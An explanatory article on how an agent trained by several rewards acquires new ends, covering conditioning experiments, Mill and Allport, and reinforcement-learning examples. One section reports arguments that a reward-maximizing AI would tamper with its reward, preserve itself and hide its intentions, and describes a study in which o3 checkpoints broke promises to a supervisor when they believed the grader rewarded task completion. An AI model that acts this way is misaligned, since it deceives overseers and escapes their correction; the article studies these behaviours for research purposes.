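# Values learned from several reward sources, and their conflict with an agent's original preferences

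## Reward, value and preference: the terms needed

Animals, people and some computer programs learn to do more of what is rewarded and less of what is punished. An agent that learns this way from several rewards at once, such as taste, pain and other people's approval, can come to want things that none of those rewards specified. It can also turn against what it wanted first, like a smoker who wishes the craving would go away. Psychologists study how such wants form in rats and children, philosophers ask which of a person's conflicting wishes should count, and AI researchers now ask both questions about language models. These groups use the same words with different meanings. For example, "reward" can mean a piece of cheese, a pleasant feeling, a signal in the brain or a goal.

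In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning by trial and error, a reward is a positive or negative number that strengthens or weakens whatever led to it. Steven Byrnes, in *Social drives 1* (2025), applies this idea to the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, circuits in its hypothalamus and brainstem produce reward signals. On his account, the reward is the signal, not the cheese. He calls the circuits innate drives and thinks humans probably have dozens of them. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses "reward" for the outcome itself, so the cheese is the reward and the number is its value. Byrnes's usage is safer here because the outcome and the number can vary independently.

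Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of someone going out for pizza with friends after work. Suppose this person, Ana, gets a reward of 6 from the taste of the pizza and 4 from her friends' approval, for a total of 10 that evening (the name and figures are invented). Taste and approval are two reward sources, meaning separate processes that contribute to an agent's total reward.

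Ana's value function is her learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. It responds when she sees the shop's sign, before she has eaten. A desire, in Byrnes's definition, is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. Ana could come to desire pizza, company or that corner table, since all were on her mind when the reward came. Her preferences rank outcomes. For example, she might rather sit with her friends and eat nothing than eat the same pizza alone.

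If she has a heavy cold and can taste nothing, the evening will yield a reward of 4, yet her estimate and her desire may be as strong as before when she sets out. If she is on a diet, she may desire the pizza but prefer, all things considered, to skip it. Pleasure is also distinct from desire. Rigoli cites a theory that people in the late stages of addiction want a drug intensely but get little pleasure from taking it, and he links the learning of ends to wanting rather than pleasure.

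### How an estimate of reward forms

The simplest learning rule fits on one line:

new V = V + a(R − V)

V is the current estimate, R is the reward just received, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 as a model of classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which a dog comes to salivate at a sound that precedes food.

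In this example, a = 0.5, R = 10 and Ana starts at V = 0 because she has never been to the shop. On the first evening the error is 10, and V rises by half of that, to 5. On the second the error is 5 and V rises to 7.5. On the third the error is 2.5 and V rises to 8.75. Each visit halves the remaining gap, so after n visits V = 10(1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches 10 but never reaches it.

When Ana has the cold, the evening is worth 4, but V stays at 8.75 until she goes, after which the rule gives 8.75 + 0.5(4 − 8.75) = 6.375. Before that visit, 8.75 is a cached value, meaning one that the agent stored from past reward and does not recalculate when the outcome it came from changes. If Ana had planned the evening step by step, remembering that she could taste nothing, she would have arrived at 4 before leaving the house. Rigoli interprets the animal evidence as showing that animals use both stored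 values and planning, and he criticizes most mathematical models of conditioning for leaving out planning.

The rule also discards how much each source contributed to the reward. Taste at 6 and approval at 4 train the same V as taste at 10 and approval at 0. The rule handles only one cue and one reward, but a full value function has to cover later rewards too. Temporal-difference learning, a widely used extension, covers them by adding the estimated value of the next situation to the reward that has just arrived.

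Stored values matter here because, on Rigoli's account, they can become things an agent pursues as ends. An acquired incentive is an outcome that was neutral at first but that the agent now seeks or avoids for its own sake. An emergent value is a general acquired incentive, such as honesty or thrift, that no single reward source specified. Rigoli imagines a person who has learned, through social approval, to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. The person's brain might then infer what these practices have in common and begin to pursue "respecting tradition", which approval never specified, even in situations where it has never brought approval. Rigoli is clear that this idea is speculative and untested.

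"Value" in this sense is narrower than some uses of the word and broader than others. One answer in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, an online discussion from 2022, distinguishes everything a person wants from the deepest values they would name if asked. An emergent value need not be one the person would name, since many thrifty people, for example, would never think to mention thrift.

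### Does the agent want the reward?

Turner's essay is the best-known argument that an agent trained by reward does not, by default, come to pursue reward. When Ana bites into the pizza, reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that brought her there: that it will be fun to see her friends, that the shop is nearby, that a slice in front of a hungry person should go into the mouth. None of those thoughts is about reward. If she had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", reward would have strengthened that thought, and over many evenings she might have come to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen.

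He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see how much our reasoning depended on its everyday meaning. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever in the robot recognises trash and picks it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to want to press it. Pressing would only train it to press more, and nothing in its history has made that attractive. A robot that cares about clean floors even has a reason to leave the button alone, because if it became obsessed with the button, it would stop cleaning.

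Turner argues that selecting for agents that collect a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that aim at it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking red objects.

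Turner states several limits to this argument. He wrote the essay about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without giving it a model of the world to plan with. He considers agents that plan by choosing the imagined future with the highest estimated reward a harder case, though he thinks the main lessons carry over. He also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he withdraws his argument that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward and so has no thoughts about it to strengthen, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

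The opposing view is older than Turner's essay. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an artificial agent's reward function is code, which a capable agent could in principle rewrite to always return the maximum. It argues that since humans can see this would raise the score, an advanced system designed to maximize reward could see it too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further, calling tampering a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously. Such an agent would also have reason to preserve itself and hide its intentions until humans could no longer stop it.

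Both arguments describe what a reward-seeker, an agent that already aims at reward, would do. Whether training produces such an agent is a disputed empirical question, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give some of the first direct evidence on it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The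 late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A model whose honesty depends that heavily on what it believes the grader rewards does not simply value honesty or the task. Still, the result doesn't refute Turner, who calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues count any model that adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about the grader, including one that pleases the grader to achieve some further goal. Their evidence of a rise over training also comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Both positions are compatible with the distinction between being trained by reward and wanting it. Reward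 always trains the agent, but whether the agent also wants reward varies between agents, and it seems more likely when the agent understood the idea of reward before training began.

### Preferences measured from a starting point

A claim that an agent's values have departed from its original preferences must specify which preferences were original. A base preference is a ranking of outcomes set by a stated starting point, and researchers use three such starting points.

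The usual starting point for a person is the innate drives. According to Rigoli, these include drives for food, water, sexual partners and the avoidance of pain. Rigoli also finds good evidence for social drives and curiosity, since very young children in every culture studied seek company and cooperation, and very young children are often curious without any further benefit. Even this baseline varies a little, since people differ in how much they like sweetness, and repeated use of a drug changes how strongly it attracts them.

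For a simulated agent, the baseline is the reward its designer originally wrote down, which is not the same as what the designer wanted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix a person's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, if Turner's trash robot keeps tidying after someone disconnects the button, whether it has departed from its baseline depends on whether that baseline is button presses or clean floors.

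A language model's starting point is its dispositions before a given stage of training. Højmark and colleagues find that the gap between the two conditions grows from 16 percentage points at an early checkpoint to 78 at a late one. This comparison covers only one stretch of one run and does not show how far either checkpoint had moved from the model as it was before any reinforcement learning.

Disagreements about whether values have departed from a baseline can't be settled unless the baseline is stated. In the 2022 discussion, one contributor held that human values have drifted far from what the brain's reward system selects for. Another asked what the brain was supposed to be aligned with, given that its learning process is a simple, local adjustment of neural connections with no intentions of its own. If people stimulated their own pleasure centres directly, we couldn't say whether that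 was a success or a failure by the brain's original standard until someone said where the standard comes from. Ana's case has the same problem. If she skips the pizza to save money, she has departed from hunger, but she may not have departed from her innate drives as a whole if her family's approval is what keeps her thrifty.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose Ana stops going to the shop on Mondays, or starts going when she never used to. Her behavior could have changed for at least four reasons, and only some of them involve a change in what she values.

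| Change | In Ana's case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | She learns that the shop closes on Mondays | She goes again once it opens on Mondays |
| A new end | She comes to want the weekly outing for itself | She keeps going after her friends move away and the pizza gets worse |
| A new weight on an old end | She has just eaten, so pizza attracts her less | The attraction returns when she is hungry |
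| Disapproval of an old end | She craves pizza and wishes she did not | She avoids the street, and the craving persists |

Facts and ends are the easiest to mix up, because either can change behaviour completely. Rigoli separates beliefs about what leads to what (opening the fridge yields chocolate nine times in ten) from the worth of each outcome (the fridge 0, the chocolate 10). Højmark and colleagues ran into the same problem in their early trials. A model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too, in which case it has a new belief but the same aim. They gave the grader and a second party, such as users, opposite preferences so that the model could not satisfy both.

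A change in the weight an agent gives a reward may not show in its behavior at first. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it delivered food again, the full rats ate it and stopped pressing after a few trials. They had to learn that food was worth less to them when they were full.

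Disapproval differs from all of these because the old desire can remain at full strength. Ana, on her diet, still has to resist pizza, unlike someone who has lost the taste for it. Her wish not to want pizza is a higher-order preference, which is a preference about her own desires.

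## How a means becomes an end

Ana's weekly outing, which began as a way to get pizza and company, may become something she wants for itself. Philosophers described this kind of change long before anyone tested it on animals. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill used it to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His opponents objected that people also desire virtue. Mill agreed that they do, and compared virtue to money. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. Because it leads to so many things they want, they come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desires for what it buys fade.

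Mill thought the love of virtue grows in the same way, out of the pleasure that good conduct brings and the pain it prevents. He approved of the process, since life would offer few sources of happiness if people could enjoy only what they had wanted at first. He also held that anything a person comes to want for itself becomes part of their happiness, so happiness remains the only end. G. E. Moore, in his chapter *Hedonism*, called this a glaring contradiction, because if people desire money in and for itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they desire. Moore's objection damages Mill's ethics but not his psychology, since a miser wants money for itself whether or not anyone counts it as part of his happiness.

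Gordon Allport's essay *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) gave the process its best-known name. Allport, an American psychologist, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may now be a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when his high standards cost him money. Allport was arguing against Freud and others who traced every adult motive to a few instincts.

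The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to this view. If a practised activity can become a motive, walking and getting dressed, which everyone practises daily, should be among the strongest motives people have. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while it is unfinished. A child learning to walk walks for its own sake until walking becomes automatic, whereas a scientist or a craftsman never finishes developing their skills. This reply fits his examples but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any lasting interest can be described as unfinished.

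A more basic weakness of Allport's experimental evidence is that habit could explain it. He cites rats that learned a task when hungry and kept performing it when full. He also cites rats whose ears an experimenter had coated with collodion, a sticky film. They were still cleaning their ears a month later, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Mill had already noted that people often do from habit what they no longer desire. The full rats, like Balleine's, may also not have learned yet that food was worth less to them when they were full. To show that a means has become an end, an experiment has to rule out both habit and the hope of getting the original reward.

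### Working for a light

Psychologists call the relevant effect conditioned reinforcement. In the usual experiment, a hungry rat repeatedly sees a light and then gets food. The rat's estimate of the light's value rises with each pairing, by the learning rule already described. The experimenter then gives the rat a lever it has never used. Pressing the lever turns on the light for a moment but delivers no food. Rats press it repeatedly, and because the lever is new, they can't be acting from an old habit.

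The rats could still be pressing because they expect food to follow the light. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested this possibility in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. As Rigoli describes the experiment, they first paired a cue with sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats sick and put them off sugar water. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats worked for the cue, which they should not have done if it mattered only as a sign of sugar water.

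Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (2007), repeated the test with eleven rats and flavoured sugar pellets. Some of the rats got lithium chloride straight after eating the pellets, until they refused to eat them. The others got the injections and the pellets on different days and kept their appetite for the pellets. The experimenters then removed the food cup and offered each rat a lever and a chain. One produced one second of the cue that had come with the pellets, and the other produced a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions the rats worked more for the pellet cue (p = 0.043), and the experimenters found no effect of making the pellets worthless (p > 0.62). The result is modest, and with so few animals the experimenters could have missed a partial loss of interest, though healthy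 rats in a further experiment by the same group showed the same pattern.

The paper's second experiment, with five rats, is more informative and shows that an animal can also work for a cue purely as a means. It relies on the learning rule, under which nothing is learned without a prediction error. Suppose one light has come with banana pellets and another with grape pellets, and rats like the two flavours equally. The experimenters now add a different sound to each light, and both combinations bring banana. The rat learns nothing about the sound added to the banana light, because that light already predicted the food. The sound added to the grape light comes with food that is exactly as good as expected but has a different flavour, so it should come to signal banana without gaining any general value of its own. The rats worked for this second sound about as readily as for a fully trained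 cue. Burke and colleagues also report, from a related study, that healthy rats stopped working for a cue of this kind once the food had been made worthless.

Working for a cue does not by itself show that the cue has become an end. The cue may be valued as a sign of a particular food or as something good in its own right, and only the devaluation test separates these two cases. An ordinary cue is probably valued in both ways at once.

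### Does the cue's value enter the rat's goals?

Rigoli goes further and argues that the cue's cached value enters the reward function, the list of outcome values that an animal uses to plan. One objection is that a reward function, by definition, cannot include cached values. Rigoli answers that anyone who accepts learned ends must accept something like this, because a cached value is just the worth a stimulus has gained in itself, apart from what it leads to. He thinks the rats that worked for the cue of a sickening food are an example of this process.

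His answer settles the definitional point, but a simpler account also fits the rats. Under temporal-difference learning, a light with a cached value of 8 strengthens the press that turns it on much as a reward of 8 would. The rat would press more and more without representing the light as a goal. The devaluation test shows that the light's value no longer depends on the food's, but not that the rat plans to get the light. To show that, an experiment would have to test whether the rat presses because it expects the light. Reviewers of *Preconditioned cues have no value*, a later paper that used the same kind of task, had a different reason to question whether working for a cue is a good test of cached value: value computed by planning might also lead an animal to work for the cue.

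The difference matters for values in the everyday sense. When the situation changes, a person who only repeats what once brought approval will not know what to do, but someone for whom tidiness has become an end can find new ways to achieve it.

### One step further from the food

If a light can gain value from food, a tone might gain value from the light. Rigoli describes experiments from 1980 in which Robert Rescorla first taught animals that a visual cue came before food. He then played a tone before the visual cue, without giving any food, and the animals came to react to the tone as well. *SSCC TD*, a modelling paper, reports that a related experiment by Peter Holland and Rescorla used 84 presentations of the light in the first phase, then 16 clicks and 16 lights in the second.

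Then the experimenters made the food worthless to the animals by feeding them until they were full or by pairing the food with sickness. The animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but kept reacting to the tone, which had been further from the food. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* cites the same pattern from Holland and Rescorla's earlier work.

This appears to clash with Parkinson's result, where rats kept working for a cue after its food had lost its value. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different things. Rescorla recorded the reaction that a cue sets off, such as salivating or looking for food, while Parkinson and colleagues recorded the work rats did to get the cue. A 2015 rat study, *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, found a similar split within a single task. Making the food worthless reduced the rats'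 visits to where it arrived but not their approaches to the cue. Rigoli concludes that the first cue is partly a means and partly an end, and that the tone is only an end.

If this generalises, a value learned from another learned value would depend less on the original reward, and a value several steps removed might not depend on it at all. For example, a person might learn to value a teacher's praise because of a parent's affection, and then learn to value punctuality because the teacher praised it. That person would still value punctuality after losing both the praise and the affection. There are three reasons for caution about this generalisation.

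The decisive experiment would test whether animals still work to obtain a second cue after the food has been devalued, and Rigoli notes that no one has run it. Sharpe and colleagues (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, did half of it. They gave rats a cue followed by two sugar pellets, twelve times a day for four days, and then presented a new cue before the first. The rats later pressed a lever to get the new cue. This shows that value spreads to the second cue, but because the food kept its value throughout, it doesn't show that the cue would stay valuable after the food lost its value.

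Distance from the reward also isn't enough to give a cue value of its own. Sharpe and colleagues trained another group of rats in the reverse order. These rats first learned that one neutral cue came before another, and only afterwards that the second cue came before food. The first cue was as many steps from the food as in the other procedure, yet the rats would not work for it. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex during cue-cue learning* reports that rats respond less to such a cue when the food becomes worthless (p = 0.02 on the first trials). A cue seems to take on value of its own only if the thing it accompanies already has value at the time. Otherwise the rat learns only that one thing leads to another. In the punctuality example, the child would have to care about the praise before it was linked to being on time.

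Results from animal studies conflict on whether a reaction to the second cue is independent of the first, and *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* lists studies on both sides. A review, *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, warns against ruling out a direct link between the second cue and the original reward, even though the two never occurred together. If the first cue (a light) reminds an animal of the food, the animal could connect the second cue (a tone) to that memory.

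Repetition may also turn means into ends. Rats that press a lever for food tend to keep pressing after the food is devalued if their training was long, and to cut back if it was short. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes one such comparison, in which some rats trained until they had earned 120 rewards and others until they had earned 360. Peter Holland found, however, that rats' reactions to a food signal stayed sensitive to the food's value even after extended training. Nobody has yet varied the amount of training in a devaluation test of conditioned reinforcement, so we don't know whether the length of time Allport's sailor spent at sea would itself matter.

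### How long an acquired end lasts

A learned end that has lost its original reward should gradually lose its own value too. If the light has a value of 8 and repeatedly comes on without food, the rule with a = 0.5 lowers its value to 4, then 2, then 1. In experiments on conditioned reinforcement, animals do gradually stop working for a cue that keeps appearing without food, a decline called extinction. The devaluation tests therefore show that a cue can keep its value for a few sessions after its food has lost value, but not that it can do so for years.

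Extinction is less complete than the rule implies, however. An animal that has stopped reacting to a cue in one cage often reacts to it again in a different cage, or simply after some time has passed. Rigoli calls these returns reinstatement. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* reports that one strain of mice took about twelve sessions to learn a response rewarded with food, and about eight to give it up once the reward stopped. When the experimenters brought back the cue that had gone with the food, either alone or with some food, the mice made about seven to ten more responses, out of a possible 30, than at the end of extinction, so the old learning was evidently still there. As Rigoli says, it is an open question whether acquired ends come back in this way, since the experiments concern reactions to cues and actions that once earned food.

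Extinction requires exposure. A light that has been paired with food loses its value by coming on without food, not by staying off. Similarly, the sailor who became a banker and never goes to sea has no chance to learn that it no longer brings what it used to. His longing could last for decades without being independent of its origins in Allport's sense, and it might fade after a month aboard ship. The workman is a better case for Allport, because he does careful work every day and goes on caring about it when it brings him neither money nor praise. But he may still get something from the work that an observer would not notice, such as relief from boredom or the satisfaction of fitting a difficult joint.

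Rigoli also cites surveys that found people's ethical values form largely in childhood and adolescence and change little afterwards. Acquired ends' resistance to extinction could explain this, but so could the fact that most adults go on living among people who reward the same values, and it would explain the finding equally well.

### From lights to money and tradition

The examples so far have been lights and tones. Unlike these, money and honesty are associated with many kinds of reward, and they are abstract.

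In 1953 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed that a stimulus paired with several innate rewards, such as food and water, becomes a more powerful reward than a stimulus paired with only one. He called such stimuli generalised reinforcers, and his examples included money, high grades and being told "This is very good". If he was right, learning from several reward sources would by itself produce unusually strong ends. Rigoli judges that experiments have given the idea modest support at best. He proposes instead that a stimulus's power depends on the number of contexts in which it predicts reward, so money would be more rewarding to someone who has spent it in many towns than to someone who has used it in a single market. The evidence for this proposal is circumstantial.

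An animal may also keep working for a generalised reinforcer without valuing it as an end. Suppose a token buys both food and water. If an experimenter makes the food worthless and a thirsty rat still works for the token, the rat may simply want water. A means to many ends is hard to devalue because all of its uses must first lose their worth. This is partly why money seems independent of any particular desire. That independence impressed Mill, but his stronger evidence is the miser, who hoards money and refuses to spend it on anything.

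The step to abstract values is harder still to support. In Rigoli's speculative account, someone who learned several traditional practices through approval comes to pursue "respecting tradition" itself. This requires a process of abstraction that experiments on conditioned reinforcement have not studied. Two other processes would produce similar behaviour. The person might take up a new traditional practice because it resembles the old ones, as a rat trained with one tone reacts to a similar tone, or because they expect the same people to approve of it. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to offer a traditional practice that looks nothing like the familiar ones to a person who no longer cares for the approval that taught them the others. If the person still chose it because it was traditional, Rigoli's account would have real support. Until someone does this, the animal work supports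 the claim that particular cues can become ends, but the extension to general values like thrift rests on analogy.

### Learning ends from someone else's choices

A means can also become an end when one agent learns another's preferences. Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes the first will serve her more vegetables, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream. This example comes from Marklund and colleagues, who show how a standard method of learning a reward function from people's choices systematically makes this mistake, and how much harm even a small amount of it can do.

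In one example, an agent moves between three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1 because it is slightly unpleasant, and an end with a large reward M. At each step in the waiting state, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. From the means, the agent can stay or move on to the end, and from the end it always returns to waiting. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

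If M = 100 and ε = 0.01 (chosen for easy arithmetic), an agent that always tries to move on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the means and one at the end. It collects −1 + 100 = 99 over these 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever gets −1 per step, the worst possible result, which Marklund and colleagues call severe misalignment.

The value of a state includes the rewards that can follow from it as well as its own reward. Compared with waiting, being at the means saves 100 steps on average, each worth 0.97, so its value is about 97. On the same scale, the value of the end is about 99, so the means is nearly as valuable as the end even though it is unpleasant in itself. Now suppose a learned reward function consists of 95% true reward and 5% value.

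| State | True reward | Value | Mixture (95% reward, 5% value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| End | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The mixture still gives the end a far higher reward than the means, and someone inspecting the table might find nothing wrong with it. But an agent that keeps going round collects 3.90 + 99.95 every 102 steps, about 1.02 per step, while an agent that stays at the means collects 3.90 at every step. The agent that maximises the mixture therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. With these figures, a share of value just above 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, however small the share, some combination of a large M and a small ε produces the worst outcome.

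The mixing comes from the way people choose. When people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they consider where each clip leaves the agent as well as what happens in it. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, a person's choice depends on the rewards within a clip plus the value of the state in which it ends. The common learning method assumes that only rewards within the clip matter. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the starting reward cancels out, and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. The method treats that difference as a difference in reward, so with enough data it learns the value function instead of the reward function. In the example, the means would then score about 97 per step and going round about 1.9. Longer clips contain more true reward, so they produce a partial mixture, which is still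 dangerous if the share of value is above the threshold.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned function rewarded being close to the key and the level could be finished only once. Marklund and colleagues' other main case is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts to reward short periods of resisting a compulsion. It might keep the patient repeating these short periods forever, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward.

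The result requires that the rewarding state be hard to revisit and that a valuable but unrewarding state be easy to revisit or stay in. The proof that the method learns the value function from one-step comparisons applies beyond the three-state example, but the two theorems about severe misalignment apply only to it. Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real systems. They admit that a company would notice and correct a therapist stuck in this loop, but doubt that correcting failures one at a time is a sound method.

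Rewarding a means is sometimes useful because it can greatly speed up learning. Researchers who study how reward functions evolve use this to explain why animals innately desire food and play, which serve reproduction only indirectly. Some ways of rewarding a means are also safe in principle. A learner could score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. In the example, moving on from the means would then score 0 and staying there −1.97, so the agent would move on. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others (2024) in which agents did poorly when the learned function only approximated this measure.

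The agent stuck at the means resembles Mill's miser, who keeps collecting money and never reaches what it was for. If Rigoli is right that cached values enter an animal's own reward function, the animal mixes reward with value much as this agent does, without needing a second agent. But the animal has a safeguard that the artificial agent lacks. A rat that works for a light without food gradually lowers its estimate of the light and stops. In the three-state example, the learned reward function is fixed before the agent starts to act, so the 3.90 never falls.

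## What happens when several rewards train one agent

Ana's evening at the pizza shop gave her a reward of 6 from taste and 4 from approval, but the learning rule used only the total of 10. Adding the sources together is the usual way to train one agent on several rewards. The sum can also count one source more heavily than another:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the two sources, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each one counts. The designer of an artificial agent chooses the weights, as companies do when they train a language model on several objectives. In an animal, the weights change with the state of its body, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry.

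Value functions add up in the same way, as long as the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, stays fixed. If Ana goes to the pizza shop every Friday whatever happens, her expected reward is the expected taste plus the expected approval, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In symbols, V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the policy's values for each source alone.

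Estimates learned from separate rewards also add up. Suppose Ana kept one estimate for taste and another for approval, both with a learning rate of 0.5. Over three evenings her taste estimate would rise to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and her approval estimate to 2, 3 and 3.5. The sums are 5, 7.5 and 8.75, the same as the estimates she learned from the combined reward. But the separate estimates keep information that the total loses. When she has a cold and can taste nothing, she could leave out the taste estimate and expect 3.5, which is much closer than 8.75 to the 4 she will get.

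### A choice that neither source ranks first

Finding the best policy is harder, because the best choice for the sum of two rewards may not be the best choice for either reward alone. Suppose Ana is picking a restaurant for dinner with her friends. She likes the food at restaurant A best, but her friends hate it. Her friends love restaurant C, but she finds the food there tasteless. Ana and her friends all think restaurant B is fairly good.

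| Restaurant | Taste | Approval | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If Ana gives taste and approval equal weight, she goes to B, although she would never go there if she cared about only one of them. The highest taste score and the highest approval score add up to 20, but no restaurant has both.

This is the simplest way for several rewards to give an agent a preference that none of them would have produced alone. Ana goes to B for the taste and the approval, so B has not become an acquired incentive. If her friends moved away and she thought it over, she would go to A. For B to become an end in itself, there would have to be a further process, like the one that gives a light paired with food a value of its own.

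If taste keeps a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are 10 for A, 6 + 6w for B and 10w for C. A beats B when w is below 2/3, because 10 is then more than 6 + 6w. B beats C when w is below 1.5, because 6 + 6w is then more than 10w.

| Weight of approval (w) | A | B | C | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 6 | A |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.2 | 7 | B |
| 1.0 | 10 | 12 | 10 | B |
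| 1.4 | 10 | 14.4 | 14 | B |
| 1.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 16 | C |

Suppose the weight of approval, w, starts at 0.60 and rises by 0.01 a week, perhaps because Ana is spending more time with these friends. For six weeks she still chooses A. In the seventh week w reaches 0.67 and she switches to B, which gives her 4 less from taste and 6 more from approval, even though w rose no more that week than in any other. She keeps going to B for the next year and a half, while w more than doubles, and switches to C in week 91.

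Someone who judged Ana's values by where she eats would see two sudden changes and miss the gradual change that caused them. A sudden change in preference is therefore weak evidence that values changed suddenly, and unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that they stayed the same. Real people would switch less sharply, because small things like the weather can decide between two nearly equal options.

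Ana's tastes didn't change during this time. When she eats at C every week, she still likes the food at A best and gets nothing from the taste of the food at C. If her starting point is her original weighting of her ends, she has moved far from it, though she has the same ends as before.

### One learner for each reward

An alternative is to give each reward its own learner and combine the learners' estimates only when the agent has to act. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a simple version of this design. Each learner uses its own reward to learn Q-values, which are estimates of the reward that will follow from taking a particular action in a particular situation. A central arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum.

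The modules have to supply a number for every action. If each one output only its highest-scoring action, the taste module would output A, the approval module would output C, and no module would output B. Separate modules can also be simpler than one large learner. The taste module, for example, needs to know the menu but not who is coming.

This design can go wrong when an action affects later options. Suppose Ana must first decide whether to go into town, where the three restaurants are, or cook for her friends at home. Cooking gives her 7 from taste and 7 from approval, a total of 14. Her best option in town is B, with a total of 12, so she should stay at home.

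Each module might use Q-learning, a standard method that values an action by assuming that the best possible action will follow it. The taste module's best action in town is to eat at A, so it values the trip at 10. The approval module's best action is to eat at C, so it also values the trip at 10. The total of 20 is higher than the 14 for staying at home, so the arbitrator sends Ana into town. Once she is there, the modules' estimates for the three restaurants are correct and the arbitrator picks B, which gives her 12. The total for the trip was too high because each module's estimate was right only if that module chose the restaurant, and they cannot both choose. People can make a similar mistake when they book a holiday expecting both complete rest and adventure.

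Sarsa, another standard method, avoids the problem by using the action that the agent actually takes next. Since the arbitrator picks B in town, both modules learn to value the trip at 6. The sum is 12, and Ana stays at home. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa modules lead the whole agent to the best policy for the summed reward, while Q-learning modules can leave it with a worse one.

The drawback is that a Sarsa module's estimates depend on the other modules' rewards. If Ana stopped caring about approval, she would eat at A whenever she went into town, and the taste module's estimate of 6 would be out of date until she had made the trip a few times. The Q-learning module's estimate of 10 would already be right. So modules that work well together have to relearn when one source's weight changes, even though their own rewards haven't.

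### Agents with several selves

Separate learners may have advantages that the theory of best policies doesn't cover. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two designs on a problem every animal faces: keeping several bodily needs satisfied at once.

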